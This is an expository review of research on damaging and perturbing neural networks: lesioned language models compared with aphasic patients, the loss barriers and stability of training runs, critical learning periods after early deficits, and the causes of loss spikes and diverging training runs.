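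In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), also at South Carolina, tested the same model with 4,000 noise settings and 50 random draws for each. They compared the results with the profiles of 278 patients in seven categories, because they merged nonwords with neologisms. A category matched if the difference was within the normal variation between two sittings of the test. For 97.8 per cent of patients, at least one run matched in six or more categories.

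That figure is the best result from 200,000 runs for each patient, so a high number is easy to reach. The group's fairer test drew only five settings at random. On average, 34.9 per cent of patients matched at least one of the five in six or more categories. Invented profiles, which drew each category's count separately from the model's results, matched 25.8 per cent of patients. When only five categories had to match, the invented profiles matched slightly more patients than the model's actual profiles did, 63.4 per cent against 62.7.

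The model's combinations of errors are therefore somewhat more like patients' than independently drawn combinations are, but the advantage is about nine percentage points and appears only under the stricter standard. Part of the advantage may arise because the counts for a patient or a model always add up to the number of pictures, while counts drawn separately may not. Both this paper and the one by Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues declare no competing interests, though each lists ALLT.AI as an affiliation of Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund.

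Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared targeted lesions with random lesions of the same size in OLMo and a related mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE. To choose the targets, they trained each model on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked its parts by multiplying weights by their gradients. They then overwrote up to 2 per cent of the parts with random weights and gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, on which a score below 93.8 out of 100 indicates aphasia. The intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, so even slight damage could push them below the threshold.

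Targeted lesions lowered the scores more than random lesions of the same size, so the choice of parts mattered. But weights with large gradients may matter for language in general, whatever the text. A better control would choose parts the same way using transcripts of healthy speakers. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions lowered the score by similar amounts at the highest dose, as one would expect if both had hit generally important parts. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more damage, which is better evidence that the two sets differ.

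### Tokens and speech sounds

An error profile doesn't show which pictures caused the errors, so a model could match a patient's profile exactly while failing on completely different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues therefore compared error rates picture by picture across 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts by LLaVA.

The researchers based their predictions on how LLaVA produces words. The model chooses from about 32,000 tokens, which reflect how often sequences of letters occur in text. It has no stage that assembles speech sounds, so "mat" should not compete with "cat" merely because the words sound alike. The researchers therefore expected the model to match patients on errors of meaning but not on formal errors or neologisms. They made no firm prediction for nonwords and missing responses.

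| Type of answer | Prediction | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | Match | 0.44 |
| No response | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Mixed | Match | 0.41 |
| Nonword | Unclear | 0.35 |
| Semantic | Match | 0.32 |
| Formal | No match | 0.11 |
| Neologism | No match | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The rarity of those errors does not explain this, because semantic errors were less common than formal errors and still matched. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues conclude that people process meaning and sound in separate stages, and that the model resembles them only in the meaning stage.

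Yang, Guan and colleagues had already found that the damaged model rarely made formal errors, which are real words that sound like the right one, though it often produced made-up words that did. Averaged over layers, formal errors never exceeded about 3.5 per cent of the model's answers, whereas they made up 38 per cent of answers from the patients in whom they were the main error. For six patients, no run of the model matched in six categories, and formal errors were the main error in four of them.

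The six positive correlations are harder to interpret than the two failures. Pictures of stethoscopes and microscopes were difficult for both the patients and the model, and difficult pictures leave room for more errors of every kind. An error category can therefore correlate even if the errors arise in different ways. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues attribute the match on nonwords to the same pictures being hard for different reasons. Leaving out missing responses, they found that the patients' most common error on a picture never matched the model's.

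Damage raised the correlation for correct answers from 0.13 in the intact model to between 0.50 and 0.57 under moderate to strong noise. However, the intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly in the July study by Yang, Guan and colleagues, so there was little variation in its answers to correlate. The failure on formal errors is not entirely clear-cut either. With noise in layer 19 alone, their correlation reached 0.27, although that is the highest value from 40 layers and may be partly due to chance.

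If the model has no stage for processing speech sounds, damage to such a stage cannot cause its sound-based errors. Yet in the brain-lesion study, the same kind of error in the same model predicted damage to brain regions that handle speech sounds. The formulas must have carried that link over from the patient data, as the preprint suggested.

The studies also disagree about which layers of LLaVA are fragile. Fridriksson's group found the earliest layers relatively robust, but Yang, Guan and colleagues, who also used proportional noise, found them the most vulnerable. Their accuracy figures averaged 20.2 per cent with noise in the first layer and 71.9 per cent with noise in the last. Until researchers explain this difference, it is hard to argue that particular layers correspond to particular parts of the brain.

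### Broken text that looks aphasic

Roll and colleagues tested whether damaged models and patients have the same mixture of symptoms. They used the same scale to score outputs from 2,528 lesions in five models, each with about a billion weights, and 6,000 human texts. For each of five types of aphasia, 1,000 texts came from people with that type, and the other 1,000 came from people without aphasia.

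| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of the repetition may have come from the models always choosing the most likely next token, which makes loops more common. That choice does not readily explain why they almost never had difficulty finding words. Another language model scored the texts, but a smaller set labeled by speech-language experts also showed a difference. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the model outputs. Of 306 human texts, 50 fitted the description of a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model outputs did.

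Part of the disagreement with the South Carolina studies may come from the kind of damage. Roll and colleagues set weights to zero, and in a model with 7 billion weights, deleting one component in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Yang, Guan and colleagues could ruin a larger model's naming ability by adding noise to one layer. But the noise was strong, with a standard deviation 1.1 to 2 times the weight it disturbed. It changed the sign of about 18 per cent of the affected weights at the lowest level and about 31 per cent at the highest. The two groups also used different tasks, so neither result rules out the other.

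Roll and colleagues searched for lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than another, and found some. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) made this search systematic. The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise normal speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and a combined class for anomic and conduction aphasia. They added a fifth class, "model scrambles", for machine failures such as stray brackets and endless loops, which the classifier would otherwise have had to label as normal or aphasic. Human experts had judged the output of earlier lesion methods to be scrambles, including output from a method that selected lesions by how closely the resulting text resembled patients' speech.

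To find a lesion, the researchers ranked a model's attention heads by how aphasic its answer became when they silenced each one. They silenced more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50 per cent, then restored any that they did not need to silence for that result. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and produced scrambles in the other 12. Experts agreed with the classifier's labels on 90 per cent of the lesioned answers they checked.

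The resemblance was narrow, though. After the search silenced 101 heads in Llama-2-13B, the model began the story of Cinderella with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this a 0.89 probability of being Broca's aphasia. On prompts that the search had not used, the models' language was still impaired, but only one of 184 answers matched the targeted type of aphasia. A patient's type of aphasia does not normally disappear when the topic changes. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also overlapped, with a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion also in the larger one, so the search had not found a separate set of heads for each type.

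The January study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues has a similar gap. Their classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia in 80 to 95 per cent of outputs from models trained on patients' transcripts, but they did not report the same check for the lesioned models. The main evidence that the lesioned models show a particular type is a handful of sample answers. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion replied "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model." Either answer could come from a model with no particular type of impairment.

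A different perturbation produced more consistent types of aphasia-like speech. The October researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers, then added that difference to its activations while it wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers as Broca-like when the model was steered towards Broca's aphasia, compared with 13 of 77 when it was steered towards Wernicke's. The models evidently encode what distinguishes the two kinds of speech, but this lets them imitate a patient without necessarily breaking down in the way a brain does.

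### Attempts to undo the damage

If a lesion impairs a model in a specifically aphasic way, reversing that change should restore normal speech. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested this by removing the aphasic direction from the activations of lesioned models. In 53 of 54 cases, the classifier no longer labeled the answer as the targeted type of aphasia, but it labeled 52 of those 53 answers as scrambles. Without a class for scrambles, the result would have looked like a cure. Removing a random direction changed the label almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases.

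Restoring the silenced heads one at a time gave a similar result. Restoring a single head was usually enough to lose the targeted label, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13 per cent were normal speech. The aphasia-like answer depended on an exact combination of silenced heads, and almost any further change disturbed it.

Several of these researchers hope to use damaged models as "digital twins", simulated patients on whom clinicians could try out treatments. Fridriksson's group also suggests simulating the course of dementia by gradually increasing the damage, although all six studies used data from people with aphasia. For these simulations to be useful, the model's damage would have to change as the patient recovers or declines. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues checked this in 68 patients who had taken the naming test at least four times. Patients whose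 naming improved faster did not reliably match models with steadily less noise (correlation −0.22, p = 0.067). The patients' scores changed little over the treatment period, so the test could have missed a real link.

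## Small disturbances early and late in training

After a disturbance during training, further training can repair the damage or amplify it. Researchers disturb training at different moments and measure how much the finished network changes to find out when its course becomes fixed. In image classifiers, a change far too small to affect performance can redirect the whole run if made at the very start, but it matters much less if made after about a hundred steps.

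### The loss barrier

To judge whether two finished networks are versions of the same solution, researchers mix their weights. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two networks with the same design, the mixture αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂ moves from the second network to the first as α goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is

B = max over α of [L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂)].

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.95. The average of the two networks' losses is 0.15, so the rise at that point is 0.80. If the rise is close to zero all along the line, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, and researchers call them linearly mode connected.

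A high barrier can also separate two networks that compute exactly the same function. The table compares the stairwell lamp network with a copy whose two hidden neurons are swapped.

| Network | Hidden biases | Output weights | Output with 0, 1 and 2 switches up | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, −1 | 1, −2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 0 | −2, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Halfway mixture | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.69 |

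Both lamps work perfectly, but the mixture never turns the light on, and the barrier is 1.69. Putting the swapped neurons back in order removes the barrier. An experimenter who finds a barrier therefore has to check whether the networks compute different things or only have their neurons in a different order.

### Copies trained on different random data

Ordinary training shuffles the training images and flips or crops them at random. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this randomness as the disturbance in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random order, flips and crops. They then found the highest error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights and subtracted the average error of the two finished networks. If the difference was below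 two percentage points, they counted the network as stable from step k.

When they made the copies before any training, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. All the networks became stable later in training, though at different times. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

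| Network | Images | Share of training completed when stable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run from step k, restarting the learning rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from those of the shorter runs, so the pattern comes from the state of the network at step k, not the training time remaining.

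After a network becomes stable and settles in a region, training continues to narrow down its position there. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with the deeper ResNet-110 and also measured curvature along the line. For copies made fairly late, the loss no longer rose between the two networks, but the curvature still did. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the strongest patterns in each layer's weights, known as the top singular vectors, settle first. Their directions converge before the rest, and networks that agree on them tend to have low barriers between them. This correlation doesn't establish that these patterns hold the network in its region.

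### Changing a single weight

Training two copies of a network on different data pushes them apart at every step, so the experiment cannot show whether one small disturbance would have been enough to separate them. Kwok and colleagues removed this continuing randomness in what they call a spawn-and-perturb experiment.

1. They trained a network for t steps.
2. They copied it and made one small change to the weights of the copy.
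3. They trained both to the end on the same batches, with the same image alterations and with arithmetic that gives the same result every time.
4. They compared the two finished networks.

Under these conditions, the final weights depend only on the weights at step t. The researchers confirmed that two unchanged copies had identical weights at the end of training. Any difference between the finished networks must therefore come from the one change and how its effects developed during training. Experimenters can also choose the size of the disturbance, whereas the data and the learning rate determine the size of ordinary training noise.

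The experiments used two kinds of change. One followed the gradient for a random batch, like an extra training step, and the other was Gaussian noise. The size of each change is given as a percentage of the size of the network's weights before training.

Researchers trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Changing the weights by 0.01 per cent at the start of training led to a large barrier between the finished networks. The researchers then changed fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing just one was enough. That change is well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. At 0.5 per cent of training, or about step 125, the same disturbances led to much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10 per cent led to any barrier.

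The learning rate was still rising at step 125 and peaked at step 500, so the early instability had largely faded before the updates were at their largest. At the start, Gaussian noise and changes along the gradient both produced high barriers, which suggests that the network's untrained state matters more than the direction of the disturbance. Later, the network withstood Gaussian noise better than changes along the gradient, so a finding of late stability holds only for the kind of disturbance tested.

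In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) altered one weight of a 14-layer classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the altered and unaltered runs had accuracies of 41.3 and 30.9 per cent. By the end of training, they had reached 90.12 and 90.0 per cent. In a one-layer network, the two runs stayed close throughout training.

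Another of their results seems to conflict with an early unstable phase. They trained copies identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the randomness differ, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as if it had differed from the beginning. Frankle's similar networks were stable well before a tenth of the way through training. However, the two groups measured different things. Networks in the same basin can still classify individual pictures differently, so their accuracies can vary without any barrier between them. The basin is fixed early in training, but many of the network's answers on individual pictures can change until much later.

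### Whether the runs learned different things

A difference in neuron order alone can create a barrier between two networks. Kwok and colleagues searched for the neuron order that brought the weights of each pair of ResNet-20 networks closest together, and the barriers did not fall. The search minimised the distance between the weights, not the barrier itself, so it could have missed a better order. But in other studies the same kind of search lowered the barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, which makes its failure here stronger evidence that neuron order does not explain these barriers.

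Reordering is one way to rewrite a network without changing what it computes. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, an experimenter can also rotate the activations that pass between layers and adjust the weights to compensate. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched for the rewriting that gave the lowest loss in the mixture of two independently trained networks.

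| Networks | Barrier before alignment | Reordering only | Rotation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) aligned both networks at once and cut the barrier between two versions of Pythia-1B from 4.60 to 0.23. The barrier for OLMo-7B remained significantly higher. So in a transformer, a barrier that remains after reordering is weak evidence that two runs learned different things. It is stronger evidence in networks like ResNet-20, where simpler alignments usually suffice.

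Comparing the activations avoids much of this difficulty. Kwok's group measured whether pictures that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other, which doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Earlier and larger disturbances left the representations in the last block less alike, and pairs with higher barriers also had less similar representations. Averaging the two networks' outputs gave higher accuracy for less similar pairs, as one would expect if the networks made mistakes on different pictures. These results are better evidence than the barriers alone that the networks learned differently.

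In ResNet-20, neither the distance between the two runs' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the curves for different sizes of disturbance were nearly the same. These results do not fit a simple account of training as chaos, in which a small gap between two runs multiplies at a constant rate. Under that account, a gap that doubled every 1,000 steps would become about 34 million times as large over 25,000 steps, and a disturbance ten times as large would always leave ten times the gap.

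Training runs may still separate exponentially over shorter stretches. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports local exponential separation, measured by the Lyapunov exponent, from almost every starting point at the learning rate that trained fastest. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) found that a small network's outcome became highly sensitive to its starting weights when the steps were large.

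### Training settings and pretraining

Of the settings Kwok and colleagues tried, a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights was the most stable against early disturbances. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 20 per cent of training, instead of the first 2 per cent, also improved stability. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but changes made at the start of training still produced barriers. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than plain gradient descent with random batches.

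The effect of batch size is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, larger batches improved stability, but the appendix reports higher barriers for them. The paper is similarly inconsistent about weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Fine-tuning usually starts from a much more stable state. Kwok's group trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10, changing one copy at the beginning of fine-tuning.

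| Size of the change | Distance between the final weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the disturbance a thousand times larger barely changed the final distance between the runs, and they stayed in the same basin even though their weights had moved far apart. When fine-tuning started from a network that had completed only 0.24 per cent of its pretraining, the barriers were similar to those of a network trained from scratch.

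The table is also relevant to accidental disturbances. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tracked language models trained on computers with faulty chips. Their loss stayed almost identical to that of a model trained on healthy hardware, but their weights drifted steadily away from that model's. The paper interprets this drift as a sign that the faults push models towards different minima. Drift alone is weak evidence of that, since the fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks also drifted but stayed in the same basin. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately injected such faults into models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and some of the faults left a lasting difference in the weights.

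More pretraining does not always make a model more stable. Kwok's group fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On QNLI and RTE, two tests of whether one text supports another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. The group suspects that this version had fitted its pretraining text too closely, and notes that it scored worse on both tests before fine-tuning. But those scores are weak evidence for this explanation, because all three versions scored between 44 and 54 per cent, close to guessing on a two-way choice.

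Longer pretraining again led to higher barriers in OLMo-1B fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. This agrees with what Springer's group found, that heavily pretrained models become more sensitive to weight noise.

### Different but equally good solutions

Two runs can both perform well even when there is a barrier between them. The BERT version with the largest barriers on QNLI also had the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, at 91 per cent compared with 89 and 84 for the less pretrained versions. It also had the highest accuracy on RTE, at 66 per cent compared with 64 for both of the others. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, average accuracy was between 88 and 90 per cent under every setting and was unrelated to the size of the barrier.

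Even the small differences in accuracy between runs can be misleading. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with particular pictures.

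Jordan found exceptions in which some runs really are worse. They occurred in very short training, in fine-tuning a large BERT model, and on test data that differed from the training data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the variance in accuracy over five seeds was 18.22 on RTE but 0.16 on QNLI. Kwok's group found barriers on both tasks, so a barrier is a poor guide to whether a model's quality depends on chance.

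Language models trained from different seeds can also become more alike again after diverging. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of such models. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, and then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) likewise found highly consistent training across 50 runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights, apart from a few outliers.

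If runs end in different but equally good solutions, the training data allow more than one adequate set of representations, and chance partly determines which one a network learns. A mechanism that researchers find in one network may therefore be specific to that run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends testing an explanation on neighbouring checkpoints and on other seeds. The same advice applies to lesion studies, because most of them examine one finished copy of each model.

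### Early deficits that leave a network worse

A temporary fault in the training data can do lasting harm to a network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract, which can permanently weaken a person's sight if surgeons remove it too late. They shrank each CIFAR-10 picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and then enlarged it to its original size, which destroyed the fine detail. They varied the number of passes the network made through the blurred pictures, but always followed them with 160 passes through clear ones.

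If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal. The researchers also tried starting a 40-pass blur at different times. It did the most harm when it began around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and hardly any when it began late. They call the sensitive phase a critical learning period, after the similar phase in young animals.

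Other deficits show that the content of the disturbance matters.

| Early training data | Lasting effect |
|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Severe |
| Random noise in place of pictures | Milder |
| Upside-down pictures | Almost none |
| Shuffled labels | Almost none |

Noise destroys more information than blur, so lost information cannot be the whole explanation. A network trained on blurred pictures learns to classify them without fine detail, and Achille and colleagues argue that this solution is then hard to change. An upside-down picture still contains edges and textures, so what the network learns from it remains useful.

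They also measured Fisher information, which reflects how much small changes to the weights alter the network's predictions. In training without blur, it was concentrated in the middle layers. After 100 passes on blurred pictures, it had moved to the later layers, and it largely stayed there once the pictures were clear. Over normal training, total Fisher information rose and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. The shift between layers is direct evidence that the early data changed how the network did the task, but it does not prove that the shift caused the higher error.

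Part of the lasting damage comes from the training schedule. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent with each pass. The rate is about 0.016 after 60 passes and about 0.0014 after 140, so a network switched to clear pictures late in training learns from them in much smaller steps. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the blur ended undid most of the damage.

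Achille's group had argued against this explanation because they found a critical period even with a constant learning rate. Their rate was 0.001, though, lower than the rate Pawlak's schedule reached after 140 passes. Their test rules out a falling rate as the only cause, but a low rate could still prevent recovery.

Pawlak also replaced the blur with a different handicap, early training on only 1,000 clean pictures. This did more lasting harm than the blur, but resetting the learning rate removed the harm completely, so the first phase of training had not made good representations permanently unreachable. Part of the blur's effect survived the reset, which is better evidence that some representations are hard to replace, although a different schedule might remove that part too.

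Later studies looked for the simplest systems that show critical periods. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them in networks that only multiply and add, and attributed them to competition between sources of information. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) suggests a narrower explanation, that the experimenters had handicapped one half of the network and the other half took over. In a related experiment, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) temporarily blurred one of two input pathways. The network never learned to combine the two properly, even after training on many pairs of clear pictures.

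None of these networks has a biological clock that makes it less able to learn with age. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that keep traces of a language from early training. It argues that scientists studying a critical period in people should first ask whether the order of experience explains it, and infer a biological window only if the effect is larger than order alone would produce.

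An early deficit can also leave damage that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Pawlak corrupted the pictures of some categories early in training and left the other categories clean. The trained network often misclassified pictures from the clean categories as belonging to the corrupted ones, even where its overall accuracy remained high. Resetting the learning rate was also less effective against this kind of deficit than against one that affected every picture.

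## Provoking loss spikes and failed training runs

Some disturbances stop a network from learning altogether. A loss spike is a sudden rise in loss during training. The loss may fall again within a few steps, settle at a worse level or diverge, meaning it stays high or keeps growing. In large models, such failures can waste a lot of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, records that training of its largest model, which has 375 billion weights, had to go back more than 250 steps on 40 occasions. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

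Repeating a large training run 20 times to find the cause of a loss spike or failure would cost too much. Researchers instead make small models fail on purpose, because they can train a small model with many random seeds and change one setting at a time. The results apply to large models only if large and small models fail for the same reasons.

### The largest stable step

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately ½λq², where q is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λq, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes q to

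q − ηλq = (1 − ηλ)q.

Every step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be less than 2/λ. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. This is why the lamp's last weight, which has a curvature of 0.5, stopped settling at a learning rate of 4.

In a bowl with the same curvature everywhere, the overshooting never stops. But the curvature of a neural network's loss varies, so a run can leave a region that is too sharply curved for its step size and settle in a flatter one.

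### A spike that ends in a flatter place

Farid illustrates this with a model that has only two weights, whose product should be 1:

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2.

Every pair of weights with a product of 1 has zero loss, and these pairs form a curved valley. Changing the weights by small amounts a and b changes their product by about w₂a + w₁b, so the loss is more sensitive where the weights are large. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), although both pairs have the same product.

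With a learning rate of 0.95, the threshold curvature is 2/0.95, or about 2.11. Each step subtracts 0.95(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ from w₁ and 0.95(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ from w₂. The table shows a run that starts where the valley's curvature exceeds this threshold.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
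| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 1.67 |
| Much later | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.000 | 2.01 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps and then falls almost to zero. The spike moves the weights to a flatter minimum, where the curvature is just below the threshold above which steps at this learning rate overshoot. The product of the weights is 1, as at any other minimum, so the model computes the same function as it would at a steeper one.

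Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behaviour in 2020 and called it the catapult phase. Training diverges at still higher learning rates. The explanation is exact for a network with two weights, but Farid lists whether the loss spikes in large runs are catapults as an open problem.

### Training at the edge of stability

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that networks approach the 2/η threshold without any outside disturbance. They used every training example at each step, which removes the randomness of small batches. The largest curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Training does not diverge there because large swings along the steepest direction push the weights towards places with less curvature, which shrinks the swings.

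Farid tested the idea in a small transformer with 56 learning rates and three random seeds. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the largest curvature ended between 1.00 and 1.21 times the threshold of 2/η. In the 26 of these runs that Farid examined more closely, curvature exceeded the threshold in two to six directions at once, but the average curvature along the steps the runs took was within 0.2 per cent of 2/η. Curvature above 2/η in some direction is therefore normal and is poor evidence that a run is about to fail.

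The boundary between success and failure was also irregular. With one seed, the model diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but trained at 2.47. An experimenter who tried a single seed and a few learning rates could easily misjudge where training starts to fail.

### Two large-model failures in small models

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) is the best-known attempt to reproduce large-model failures with less compute. Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate to make small language models fail in two ways that other researchers had seen in much larger ones.

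One kind of training failure begins when attention scores grow too large. A transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100 per cent. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73 and 27 per cent. If the scores grow to 20 and 10, one token gets more than 99.99 per cent, and small changes to the scores barely change the shares, which gives training almost no signal to learn from. The remedy, QK-layernorm, normalises the two lists of numbers that the model multiplies to get each score, which keeps the scores from growing without limit.

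The other failure begins in the output logits, the scores for possible next tokens. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual loss does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting together. The team behind PaLM, a large Google language model, had already met this problem and added a penalty called z-loss,

c × (log Σ exp(zᵢ))²,

where zᵢ are the logits and c is a small constant, usually 0.0001. The penalty grows as the logits move far from zero.

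### Random tokens in the training data

Engineers often blame failed runs on bad data. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* by mixing random tokens into clean text. They trained each combination of model and data with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps, so a spike that recovered quickly did not count. At every model size, none of the 20 runs on clean text diverged.

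Noise did cause training to diverge. Random tokens drawn from a set of five did more harm than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, and inserting them between real tokens did more harm than overwriting real tokens. Whether the five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. When tokens from the set of five were inserted between real tokens, a model with 540 million weights never diverged with noise at 30 per cent of the tokens and always diverged at 70 per cent.

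Larger models failed more often, mainly because they had more layers. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in three of 20 runs (15 per cent) with only 5 per cent noise. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, so this result alone is weak evidence, but the same trend appears across several depths and amounts of noise.

The group then compared these failures with failures caused by a high learning rate on clean text, choosing settings that made the two about equally common. It measured the largest attention score at step 1,000, about when the earliest runs diverged. Settings with high learning rates began to produce failures when the score passed about 4,000, while settings with noisy data did so at about 1,800. Higher learning rates also made the weights larger, but more noise did not.

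Zhang, Garg and colleagues conclude that the two failures have different mechanisms and that engineers can use the scores to tell them apart. The measurements show that the failures develop differently, but their final stage may be the same. QK-layernorm prevented every noise-induced divergence, even at 70 per cent noise, and it is also the standard remedy for the attention failure at high learning rates, so its success doesn't identify what set off a failure. It also doesn't make the noise harmless, because among runs that stayed stable, those with more noise still predicted clean text less well.

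### Rounding errors and failures that arrive late

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used rounding to explain why drifting output logits cause trouble even though a shared shift should leave the probabilities unchanged. Most large runs use a 16-bit format in which the available values near 1,000 are 4 apart. Suppose two logits should be 3 and 1, which makes the first token about 7 times as likely as the second. If both drift up by 1,000, the computer rounds 1,003 to 1,004 and 1,001 to 1,000. The gap doubles, and the first token becomes about 55 times as likely.

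To test this explanation, the group trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, far more than usual for that size, and varied only the precision of the output layer. Models with the lowest precision failed first, and those with mixed precision failed later. All five runs at full 32-bit precision stayed stable to the end. The logits grew in these runs too, so growth alone was not enough to cause a failure in that time. Rounding errors rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. Three remedies, including z-loss, kept the errors small and prevented failures.

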